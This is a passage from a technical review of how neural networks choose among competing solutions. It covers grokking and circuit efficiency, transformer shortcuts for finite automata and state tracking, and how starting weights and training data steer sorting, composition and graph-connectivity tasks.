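The cost of memorising should grow with the number of training examples, *D*. Suppose a network has fitted *D* examples and someone adds one more. If the network already predicts the new example correctly, its weights can stay as they are. If it doesn't, training has to change the weights to fit the new example, which will usually increase the norm needed for logits of a given size. A general circuit is nearly always in the first position and a memorising circuit in the second. The general circuit's cost *P*_gen therefore stays constant, while the memorising circuit's cost *P*_mem(*D*) rises. The critical dataset size is the point where they meet:

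$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 30 to give the correct answer a logit of 10, whatever the dataset size *D*, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of √*D* for the same logit, so that each stored example adds 1 to its squared norm. The two norms are then equal at *D* = 900. The last column of the table uses the formula for a mixture, with κ = 1.2.

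| Training examples (invented) | Memorising norm | Memorising penalty, ½*P*² | General penalty, ½*P*² | General circuit's share of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 200 | 450 | 23% |
| 900 | 30 | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1,250 | 450 | 82% |

Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so the crossing stays at 900. The critical size should therefore not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as long as it is above zero. On a task with only 800 possible inputs, memorising would still have the smaller penalty even if the network trained on all of them.

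Varma and colleagues tested how the parameter norm needed for logits of a given size changes with dataset size *D*, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. They trained on random labels to obtain networks that could only memorise. For the general circuit, they used large datasets and checked that waves in *a* + *b* − *c* made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. The norm needed rose with *D* in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the general ones. However, it varied considerably between seeds for both circuits, and some memorising circuits needed a smaller norm than some general ones.

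### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In the first, which they call ungrokking, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. This differs from ordinary forgetting, where a network loses an old skill while learning from new data, because the researcher only removes examples.

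To test it, they trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on subsets of different sizes with several strengths of weight decay. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed sums fell sharply from near-perfect to near zero. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory requires. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten seeds each. Accuracy on the remaining training sums stayed at 100%, and at intermediate sizes accuracy on the removed sums settled between near zero and near-perfect. Ungrokking also appeared in many of nine further tasks, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

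The second prediction, semi-grokking, was more tentative. Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so training might end with either one or with a mixture that raises test accuracy late and only partially. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In a run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient generalising circuit, but they did not identify it.

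Semi-grokking occurred in six of 200 runs, which shows that it can happen but not that it is typical. The critical size also depended on where training started. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already grokked ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. They also found that networks starting from a general circuit reached a lower training loss on small datasets than those starting from random weights. The randomly started runs had evidently not found the best available solution, even though the researchers judged them to have converged.

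### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, followed the competition at the level of individual neurons. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 values, each +1 or −1. The label was the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network had to discover. To find the neurons that determined the output, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights first and kept the smallest set that still gave the full network's predictions.

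As test accuracy jumped to 100%, this set shrank by orders of magnitude, to six neurons in three runs and eight in two. Until just before the jump, these neurons had about the same average norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the others' norm decayed. Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as a sparse subnetwork replacing a dense one. This fits the idea that weight decay moves norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one, although they tracked norms and not logits per unit of norm.

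A network with four neurons can compute the same product, but none of the five runs found it, so the winning subnetwork was not the smallest possible. The early, dense solution sometimes does more than memorise. In transformers trained on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test sums whose reversed version was in the training set. The networks had apparently learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* before they learned to add. On modular division, where reversing the numbers changes the answer, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

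### Lazy and rich training

Efficiency, as Varma and colleagues define it, affects training only through weight decay, yet networks can grok without any. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that covers these cases. In lazy training, the weights move so little from their starting point *w*₀ that the network behaves like its own linear approximation:

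$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradient in this formula acts as a fixed set of features of the input *x*, and training only adjusts how much each feature counts. In rich training, the features also change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network that groks first fits its training data with its initial features, which generalise badly, and only later learns better ones.

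Their counterexample to explanations based on weight decay is a network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on 90% of the sums modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, squared-error loss and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased. They also controlled the delay before generalisation by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A larger constant makes training lazier, because smaller changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it far enough removed the delay.

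The same control worked in a one-layer transformer that did use weight decay. Increasing the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and increasing the output scale from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay speeds up grokking by pushing the network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses two such phases, a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one. However, Kumar and colleagues found that their transformer departed from its linear approximation early and still grokked. They conclude that a move from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalization.

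The rising norm shows that grokking does not require the norm to fall. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the generalising circuit is more efficient. Without weight decay, there may be little pressure on either circuit to reach its lowest-norm form, and the total norm also includes random starting weights that neither circuit needs. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for this case. They speculate that gradient descent has another bias towards the generalising circuit, in addition to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay weakens but still happens without it, though they did not test this idea.

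The two accounts mostly explain different things. Efficiency is about which circuit should dominate at the end, given weight decay and enough time, while laziness is about how long the network relies on its starting features. Kumar and colleagues also require enough data for generalization to be possible, so a minimum dataset size is not enough to tell the two accounts apart. The minimum that *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures in networks of 12,000 parameters, and relates to the critical size, therefore gives only limited support to efficiency. The finding that the point of ungrokking does not change with weight decay is more specific evidence for efficiency.

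### Later tests, and the questions efficiency leaves open

Varma and colleagues could not explain why general circuits develop slowly, or why the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied the timing by training two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the modular division problems for ten prime moduli between 97 and 139. For each width, they separately measured how long the network took to generalise and how long the same design took to memorise random labels containing the same amount of information.

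Some of the smaller networks generalised with no delay, even though they had enough capacity to memorise the data. Larger networks memorised faster, and beyond a certain size they memorised before they generalised. The size at which all ten seeds began to grok closely tracked the size at which memorising and generalising took equally long, with a rank correlation of 0.988 over the ten moduli, but was typically about 32% smaller. Song and Ye also fitted curves to the two times and predicted that, above a modulus of about 168, networks of any size would fail to grok consistently. They found five exceptions, at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. These results support the assumption that grokking requires memorisation to be faster than generalisation. They don't test efficiency, and the results for depth and for the scale of the starting weights were inconclusive.

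Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) present a more direct challenge in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a teacher network to grok addition and subtraction modulo 113, then trained a student modulo 107 to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. With 20% of the data, the student generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its norm rose. Networks trained without the teacher had still not generalised after 30,000 iterations. Singh and colleagues conclude that grokking can occur below the critical size and does not require a falling norm.

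The second conclusion agrees with Kumar and colleagues, but the first depends on what counts as the critical size. Singh and colleagues put it at 25% of the data because their networks did not grok at or below that level in the time allowed. Varma and colleagues saw full generalization with 12% of a similar dataset, after 18 million epochs. Twenty per cent of the sums modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs. The teacher also gives the student information that a network trained on plain labels lacks. The experiment shows that a teacher can make generalization much faster, but it provides little evidence about which circuit is more efficient.

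Most of these studies infer a change of circuit from test accuracy, which can be misleading. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports networks whose behaviour looked like grokking although the generalising circuit had not formed. The finding is limited to transformers that share parameters, and the search for training data that produces the effect was not exhaustive.

Efficiency is less useful for predicting the winner when both competitors are general algorithms. Adding examples doesn't change the norm that either algorithm needs to produce logits of a given size, so the argument for a critical dataset size doesn't favour either. A researcher would have to measure that norm for each algorithm. The variation between seeds suggests that the norms differ. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of frequencies need a smaller norm than others, while He, Wang and colleagues trace each neuron's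 frequency to its starting weights. If efficiency also explains why weight decay favoured different rules in bracket networks of different depths, the more efficient rule must change with depth.

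## Finite automata: parallel shortcuts and step-by-step solutions

Modular addition combines only two numbers. Other tasks, such as following a chess game or the variables in a running program, seem to need at least one step per input, because every input changes a situation that the network has to keep up to date. The simplest model of such a task is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

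$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t).$$

The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. The symbol 1 switches between them and the symbol 0 changes nothing, so after the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 the state is odd.

The obvious algorithm for *T* inputs applies δ once per input. A recurrent network can do this at any length, because it repeats the same update for every symbol. A transformer usually has far fewer than *T* layers, so it cannot run this algorithm by applying δ once per layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies which algorithms a transformer could use instead and whether training finds them. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than *T*. A shortcut takes fewer sequential steps but can still be exact.

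### Composing functions in a tree

Two actions can reorder a row of three objects, ABC. "Swap" exchanges the first two objects, and "rotate" moves the first object to the end. If the inputs are swap, rotate, rotate, swap, the row goes from ABC to BAC, ACB, CBA and finally BCA. Working this out step by step takes four updates, and each needs the result of the one before.

A tree needs only two rounds. In the first round, the network combines the first two actions and, in parallel, the last two. Swap then rotate has the same effect as exchanging the last two objects, and rotate then swap has the same effect as exchanging the first and last. In the second round, the network combines these two exchanges, which turn ABC into ACB and then BCA.

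The step-by-step algorithm stores arrangements as its intermediate results, whereas the tree stores functions from one arrangement to another. "Exchange the first and last" describes the second half of the sequence whatever the arrangement was at the midpoint, so the network can compute it without knowing that arrangement. Each round doubles the number of actions that a stored function covers, so *T* inputs need about log₂ *T* rounds, or seven for 100 inputs.

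This works for every finite automaton, because each symbol defines a function from states to states, and composing functions gives the same result however they are grouped. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with depth of order log *T* can compute the tree. Its embedding size grows in proportion to the number of states, |*Q*|, and the width of its feed-forward layers in proportion to |*Q*|².

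### Constant depth, and the automata that resist it

Some automata allow even shallower solutions. Parity, for example, needs only one layer for inputs of any length *T*. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly gives the number of ones, and the feed-forward layer converts this count to even or odd. With ordinary neurons, the feed-forward layer has to store the answer for each count separately, so its width grows with *T*.

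Counting also solves the three-object task. Moving a swap ahead of a rotation reverses the direction of the rotation. In the example, moving the last swap to the front leaves two swaps, which cancel, followed by two backward rotations, which equal one forward rotation and take ABC to BCA. The network therefore only needs to count swaps modulo 2 and rotations modulo 3, counting a rotation as backward if an odd number of swaps comes after it.

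Liu and colleagues generalise this with the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks automata into simpler parts, much as a number factors into primes. For solvable automata, the parts are modular counters and small memory units, connected so that later parts read the outputs of earlier ones. One transformer layer can run either kind of part. Every solvable automaton therefore has a solution whose depth is at most of order |*Q*|² log |*Q*|, regardless of input length, although the width can grow exponentially with the number of states. The theorem does not give a practical way to find the parts, so training would have to find them.

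Non-solvable automata contain a group of rearrangements that does not break down into counters. The smallest such group is A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps. S₅, the group of all 120 permutations, is also non-solvable. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth works for these automata at every length if its width grows only polynomially with *T* and its numerical precision only logarithmically. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most theorists expect but nobody has proved. Circuits of fixed depth built from majority gates can solve the problems in TC⁰, and circuits of logarithmic depth built from simple logic gates can solve those in NC¹.

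### Which automata training can solve

These results describe what a transformer can represent. To see what transformers learn in training, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using fresh random sequences of 100 symbols. The networks had to output the state after every symbol. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy at some depth. A network with at most 16 layers cannot perform 100 updates one at a time, so the successful networks must have learned some kind of shortcut.

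For seven of the automata, the table gives the smallest depth at which the best run reached 99%, along with the median run's result at that depth.

| Automaton | Constant-depth solution known? | Layers needed | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of bracket, nested up to four deep | Yes | 1 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Position on a line of nine squares | Yes | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | Yes | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
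| Even permutations of four objects (A₄) | Yes | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| All permutations of four objects (S₄) | Yes | 13 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Even permutations of five objects (A₅) | No | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| All permutations of five objects (S₅) | No | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

Harder automata generally needed more layers, but these depths don't show the theoretical boundary between solvable and non-solvable automata. A₅ needed fewer layers than A₄, even though A₅ contains A₄. Liu and colleagues suggest that A₅'s labels may be more informative, since each one identifies one of 60 states instead of one of 12. At a length of 100, the tree needs only seven rounds, so the experiment also can't distinguish constant depth from logarithmic depth.

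The gap between the best and median runs shows that enough layers did not guarantee success. Parity has only two states, but many runs failed on it, plausibly because changing any single input changes the answer. Extra depth sometimes made training worse. On three independent parity counters run together, the best accuracy was 100% with 10 layers but 80.6% with 16.

For most of these networks, the evidence does not show which shortcut they learned. The line of nine squares is a partial exception. Each symbol moves a marker left or right unless a wall blocks it, so the marker's position depends only on its last contact with a wall and the moves since then. A two-layer solution adds up the moves and finds that last contact. In trained four-layer networks, Liu and colleagues found first-layer heads with nearly uniform attention, which suits adding up moves, and last-layer heads that attended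 to the most recent contact.

### How the shortcuts fail

Counting ones solves parity exactly only if the network maps every count that can occur to the correct parity. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on sequences of 40 symbols in which zeros and ones were equally likely, then tested them on sequences with different proportions of ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, while an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, stayed at 100%.

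In training, a full sequence contained 20 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If only a tenth of the symbols are ones, the average is 4, which is five standard deviations lower. Errors were more frequent at counts further from the training average. The step-by-step solution still works at these counts, because its only intermediate quantity is the state, and both states are common in training.

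The failures were also more frequent at low counts than at equally unusual high ones. In training, low counts occur mainly near the start of a sequence, so the networks may have linked the count to the position. Shifting the position numbers at random during training greatly improved accuracy at low counts, which supports this explanation. The shifts also improved accuracy on sequences of up to 128 symbols, where it otherwise dropped quickly, but did not make it perfect. The exact tree would have avoided the problem with counts, so these failures come from the solution that training found, not from a limit on what a transformer can represent.

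A scratchpad lets a transformer use the step-by-step solution, computing each state from the previous state and the new input. During training, the network reads each input followed by the state that input produced, and at test time it reads its own predicted states instead. The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer sequences, since a network can ignore the written states and keep using the parallel shortcut. When Liu and colleagues also biased attention towards recent positions, the networks stayed accurate at other proportions of ones and at longer lengths. This solution is slower than the shortcut because the network has to produce the states one after another.

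### Rare errors in a one-bit memory

Simulating the memory units in the Krohn–Rhodes construction is a simpler task than counting. The simplest unit, a flip-flop, stores one bit. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) turned it into a prediction task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. The task has three instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network must output the last bit written. For example, the answer to "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read" is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent an exact solution, in which a head attends to the most recent write instruction.

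The training sequences had 512 symbols, and about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Transformers could appear perfect on held-out sequences of this kind, but errors appeared when the researchers tested sequences with 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions. The training distribution can produce all of these sequences, but so rarely that ordinary testing doesn't detect the errors. Testing on random lists missed the errors of one sorting solution in the same way.

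The search for a remedy involved training 10,625 transformers. Larger networks, more data and various forms of regularization lowered the error rate, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but none removed the errors reliably. The rate also varied widely between random seeds and even between checkpoints of the same run. Training on a mixture of common and rare kinds of sequence worked best, with no detectable errors in six of 25 runs. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of its 100 runs.

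One possible cause is that attention weights are never exactly zero. If the right position has a score *c* higher than each of the others, its share of the attention among *n* positions is

$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n-1}.$$

With *c* = 5, chosen for illustration, the share is 60% among 100 positions and 23% among 500. A fixed advantage therefore has less effect in longer sequences. But this cannot explain errors on sequences with many recent writes. Liu and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on diffuse attention, which cut errors about tenfold. Some of these networks concentrated their attention on the wrong write instruction.

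### Two algorithms for composing permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used stronger tests to identify which shortcut a network had learned. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The model had to give the arrangement after each permutation. They compared the model with four candidate algorithms: the step-by-step algorithm, a constant-depth parallel algorithm, and two tree-based ones.

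The associative algorithm is the tree described above. If *a_t* is the action at position *t*, the internal state *h* at that position after layer ℓ contains the product of the last 2^ℓ actions:

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\;h_{t,\ell-1} = a_{t-2^\ell+1}\cdots a_t.$$

The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the final permutation is even or odd. Any permutation can be built from swaps, and the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. The network can therefore count the odd actions in a few early layers, which rules out half the possible answers. It then uses a tree-like procedure to find the answer among the rest.

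In the ABC example, the two swaps are odd and the two rotations are even, so the final arrangement is even and must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The remaining information could be the final place of C, which is the middle. Both ACB and BCA have C in the middle, but only BCA is even. Trained models that used this algorithm on three objects grouped the six arrangements into three pairs of one even and one odd, but the pairs differed between runs.

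Activation patching distinguishes the two algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas made pairs of sequences that differed only in the first action. At a chosen layer, they replaced the internal states at all positions up to *t* in one run with those from the other. Under the associative algorithm, information about the first action moves about twice as far with each layer, so the number of positions they must replace to change the answer grows exponentially with depth.

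The parity-associative algorithm gives the same pattern only when both answers are even or both are odd. When one is even and the other odd, the parity information reaches the final position in the early layers, so replacing the states at earlier positions after those layers no longer changes the parity. The model then gives an answer with the wrong parity, even if the rest of the information is right. Averaged over all pairs, the replacement has about half of its full effect across a wide region.

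Other measurements were consistent with the patching results. In parity-associative models, a linear probe could recover the parity well before the layer that contained the full arrangement. Some heads in these models attended mainly to odd actions. With three objects, the clearest such head gave odd actions significantly more attention than even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

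Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of the step-by-step algorithm or the fully parallel one. A constant-depth solution exists for three objects, so its absence there reflects what training selects rather than what the network can represent. A network that follows either algorithm must pass the tests for it, but passing them does not prove that the network follows the algorithm exactly.

Models of both types handled sequences almost perfectly up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In parity-associative models, the parity was still correct at lengths where the full arrangement was already wrong, which suggests that the second stage is the weaker one. In associative models, the parity and the full arrangement failed at the same length.

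### What steers the choice

Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which algorithm a model learned. Architecture and starting weights also affected how likely each algorithm was. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from random weights. Size had little effect within either family. The two families differ in several ways, including how they encode positions, and the experiments do not show which difference matters.

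Li, Guo and Andreas also steered the choice by training models on another task first. Models that first learned to predict only whether the final arrangement was even or odd went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative algorithm. To steer models towards the associative algorithm, they first trained them from random weights to predict the next token in artificial documents. The tokens were permutations, and each document drew them from a mixture of topics that favoured different permutations. All these models then learned the associative algorithm. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no such effect, so the statistical structure of the text mattered, but why it discouraged the parity-associative algorithm is unclear.

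The two types separate early, so the researchers classified the models in these comparisons after 10,000 training steps, using how each model's parity and arrangement accuracy changed with sequence length. Parity-associative models first learned the parity for the whole 100-step sequence and only later the arrangement. Associative models learned both together, converged faster and tended to reach a lower loss.

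Training can therefore settle on an algorithm with a higher loss and worse length generalization. This may happen because counting parity reduces the loss early. With three objects, knowing the parity raises the chance of guessing the arrangement from one in six to one in three. After that, the remaining error only drives the network to learn the rest of the arrangement, with little pressure to replace the parity count with a full tree. This explanation fits the order of learning and the effect of the parity task, but Li, Guo and Andreas did not test it directly. A curriculum of gradually longer sequences, meant to make the parity count less useful at the start, had no clear effect. Two of the five GPT-2 models trained this way learned the associative algorithm, and three learned the parity-associative one.

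### Sparse feedback and recurrent models

All these permutation models received the correct arrangement after every action. Ordinary text and code reveal the state much less often. Liu and colleagues had already found that hiding most of the states during training hurt transformers on permutations of five objects, while an LSTM was unaffected. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar result for a pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on interactive Python sessions of 64 commands that rearranged five objects. The model quickly lost the ability to track the state as the gaps between revealed states grew.

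The same paper compares a transformer with two versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates its memory by multiplying it by a matrix at each token. The matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales particular directions, can lie between −1 and 1 in one version but only between 0 and 1 in the other. Swapping two values reverses the sign of their difference, which requires an eigenvalue of −1, so a network without negative eigenvalues cannot make a swap in one such update. The paper classes only the version with negative eigenvalues as capable of state tracking, and concludes that architecture determines whether the ability extends beyond the training conditions.

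The researchers rescaled this version's heads one at a time to find where it tracked the state. Only one head affected how accurately the model predicted states. This suggests that the model updates the state step by step inside a single recurrent head, because a tree would need several layers.

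## Sorting and graph connectivity: effects of initialization and training data

Li, Guo and Andreas steered their permutation models towards one algorithm by first training them on a different task. A small change to the starting weights can have the same effect in sorting, and so can the choice of training examples in graph connectivity.

### One-stage and two-stage sorting

Gatmiry and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The network reads the list, then outputs the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just output. One attention layer is enough for this, so the second is spare.

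Deleting the second attention layer revealed two classes of solution, one-stage solutions that do not need that layer and two-stage solutions that do. Both need the first attention layer. On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks remain almost perfect while the one-stage networks fail.

In a one-stage network, most attention goes to the correct next number, but some goes to other numbers slightly larger than the current one. Sometimes a wrong number gets the most attention and the network still outputs the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that attention only picks out a few candidates and that the feed-forward layers select one.

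### Small gaps and a narrower search

The gap is the difference between a number and the next larger one in the list. For *K* numbers drawn from 1 to *N*, the average gap is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). With *N* = 128, that is 7.6 for lists of 16, about 2 for lists of 64, and exactly 1 for lists of 128. Any given gap equals 1 with probability *K*/*N*, or one in eight for lists of 16. Gaps of 1 are therefore common in training, but a list of 16 made up mostly of them is extremely rare.

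The one-stage solution makes errors on these crowded lists. In one test, the networks had trained on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 256, where the probability of a list of consecutive numbers is about 10⁻³⁹. On lists of consecutive numbers, the two-stage networks made no errors, while the one-stage networks got 89% of the positions right.

In most two-stage networks, the first attention layer can handle a gap of 1 without the second, but larger gaps require both. Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this by redirecting each layer's attention to a wrong number and recording how often the network output that number. At a gap of 1, redirecting either layer could change the answer. At a gap of 20, redirecting the second layer nearly always changed it, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution almost never did.

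The first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search. At average gaps, the first layer attends to the correct next number about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%. In another intervention, the current number was 250 and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number *x*. The number that then got most of the second layer's attention usually lay between 250 and *x*, and it increased with *x* until it levelled off at about 300. Gatmiry and colleagues infer that the first layer passes on an upper bound, so the second has to rank only the numbers between the current number and that bound.

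This mechanism probably matters less on the longest lists, because the pattern did not hold when *x* was very close to the current number. On those lists, the precision of the first layer is likely to matter more. At the training length, the first layer of a one-stage network gives noticeable attention to about 3.6 numbers, compared with 1.5 in a two-stage network. On lists eight times as long, these rise to 8.7 and 3.1.

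The failure on longer lists also depends on the architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every network they trained handled longer lists, including those with one-stage solutions. The link between using the second layer and length generalization was therefore found only in networks with one head per layer.

### The reversal in minimum-finding

Finding the minimum of a list is the first step of sorting it. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same design to do this on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some networks again used the second attention layer and others did not, but here the one-stage solutions generalised better to longer lists.

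Two-stage networks made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is more common in longer lists. One-stage networks made fewer errors on these lists but more on lists with repeated numbers, possibly because the repeats dilute attention, as may also happen in the flip-flop task. The minimum gets more attention than *n* copies of the next number combined only if its score is higher by more than ln *n*, which is 4.6 for 100 copies. The second layer may help produce such a large advantage, although the researchers did not establish this.

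A third task, greedy coin denomination, gave results closer to those for sorting. The network repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits, so with coins of 1, 4 and 9 and a target of 14, the remainders are 5, 1 and 0. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but this correlation was weaker than in sorting, and the networks formed a continuous range instead of two classes.

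The common expectation that simpler solutions generalise better holds for minimum-finding but not for sorting, if simplicity means using fewer attention layers. The sorting result also complicates the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program solves the task, since such a program exists for sorting and models trained from many seeds still fail to generalise. But the number of layers is a crude measure of simplicity. Gatmiry and colleagues did not measure description lengths or learning coefficients, so their results don't rule out a better measure that predicts both outcomes. For these tasks, it is more useful to ask which kinds of input become common at longer lengths and whether a given solution can handle them.

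### Steering with the starting weights

Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 sorting networks whose random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01 in both layers, and 26 became two-stage. When they raised the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013, all the networks became two-stage. When they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012, none did.

This fits the idea of a race in which the layer with larger starting weights develops first. The second layer of a one-stage network almost never attends to the number the network outputs, which also fits this idea.

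Some networks whose second layer started at 0.013 relied too heavily on that layer and handled long lists less well than other two-stage networks. The method also gave less control over the solution in four-layer networks. When all layers started at the same scale, none of 50 seeds ended with a solution that needed only the first attention layer. Halving the starting scale of the later three layers produced 14 such solutions.

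The task and the size of the network also affect which algorithm the network learns. Nearly all networks were one-stage when the numbers ranged from 1 to 64, but most were two-stage when the range extended to 512, perhaps because one attention layer may struggle to tell so many values apart. Increasing the embedding dimension had the opposite effect: with numbers up to 256, every network was two-stage at a dimension of 32 and none was at 80. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a wider network can separate the values with smaller weights, which training reaches more easily when the initial weights are small.

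Both results fit the idea that training uses the second layer when the task is hard for the available capacity. The effect of list length fits this idea less well, because the share of two-stage networks rose and fell as the training lists got longer.

### Changing the overall scale

Other researchers have steered training by scaling the starting weights of all layers together. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a task with four operations, numbered 1 to 4: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each input contains a number and a pair of operations to apply in order. The training data gave correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs. For the pair (3, 4), the answers were always the number minus 6, when they should have been the number minus 10. The researchers held out the reverse pair (4, 3) as the test.

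Suppose the number is 50. A network that has learned the separate operations should answer 40 for the pair (4, 3). A network that treats the two orders as the same should copy the exception and answer 44. Both solutions fit the training data. Networks with small starting weights tended to answer 40, while those with larger ones tended to answer 44. Deep networks with still larger starting weights had poor accuracy even on pairs in the training data.

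Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the solutions. A network that starts with small weights must build its capacity gradually, so it tends to find the solution that needs the least capacity. Four operations cover every pair but the exception, whereas treating each pair as a unit requires ten separate mappings, even if the order within a pair is ignored. The evidence is limited because they trained with nine learning rates for each setting and reported the highest accuracy for each answer separately. The results therefore show which solutions a given scale makes possible more clearly than how often each one occurs.

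Later experiments in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) left both orders of the pair out of the training data. With large starting weights, the networks mostly memorised. With intermediate weights, they handled new numbers with familiar pairs but failed on the missing pairs, and with small weights they handled both. Stronger weight decay also favoured learning the separate operations.

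However, starting with smaller weights can also hurt generalization. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers on a similar task whose operations were eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols. At a moderate starting scale, all 12 seeds reached at least 84% accuracy on unseen pairs. At less than half that scale, only eight of 12 exceeded 50%. Without weight decay, accuracy stayed at chance at every scale tested.

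Ali also found that the timing of weight decay mattered. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy on unseen pairs reached up to 93% when weight decay was applied for a quarter of training in the middle of the run, but only 15% when it was applied only in the first quarter. Such a large effect needs replication, because with the stated hyperparameters, weight decay over a quarter of training would by itself shrink a weight by only about 6%.

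In sorting, the overall scale of the starting weights is a less reliable way to control which solution training selects. Gatmiry and colleagues found that very large starting weights almost always led to one-stage solutions, while some intermediate scales favoured one solution and some the other. Changing the balance between the layers had a much more predictable effect.

### Capacity in graph connectivity

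A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges links them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to identify every connected pair in random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate ten-node groups with an edge between every pair of nodes in each group.

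The reliable method extends paths layer by layer. Let *A* be a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge, and for each node paired with itself. Each entry of *A^k* counts the ways to get from one node to another in *k* steps, where staying in place counts as a step. If a layer's input contains *A^m*, attention can multiply three copies of it to produce *A^{3m}*. The reach therefore triples with each layer, from 3 steps after one layer to 9 after two and 27 after three.

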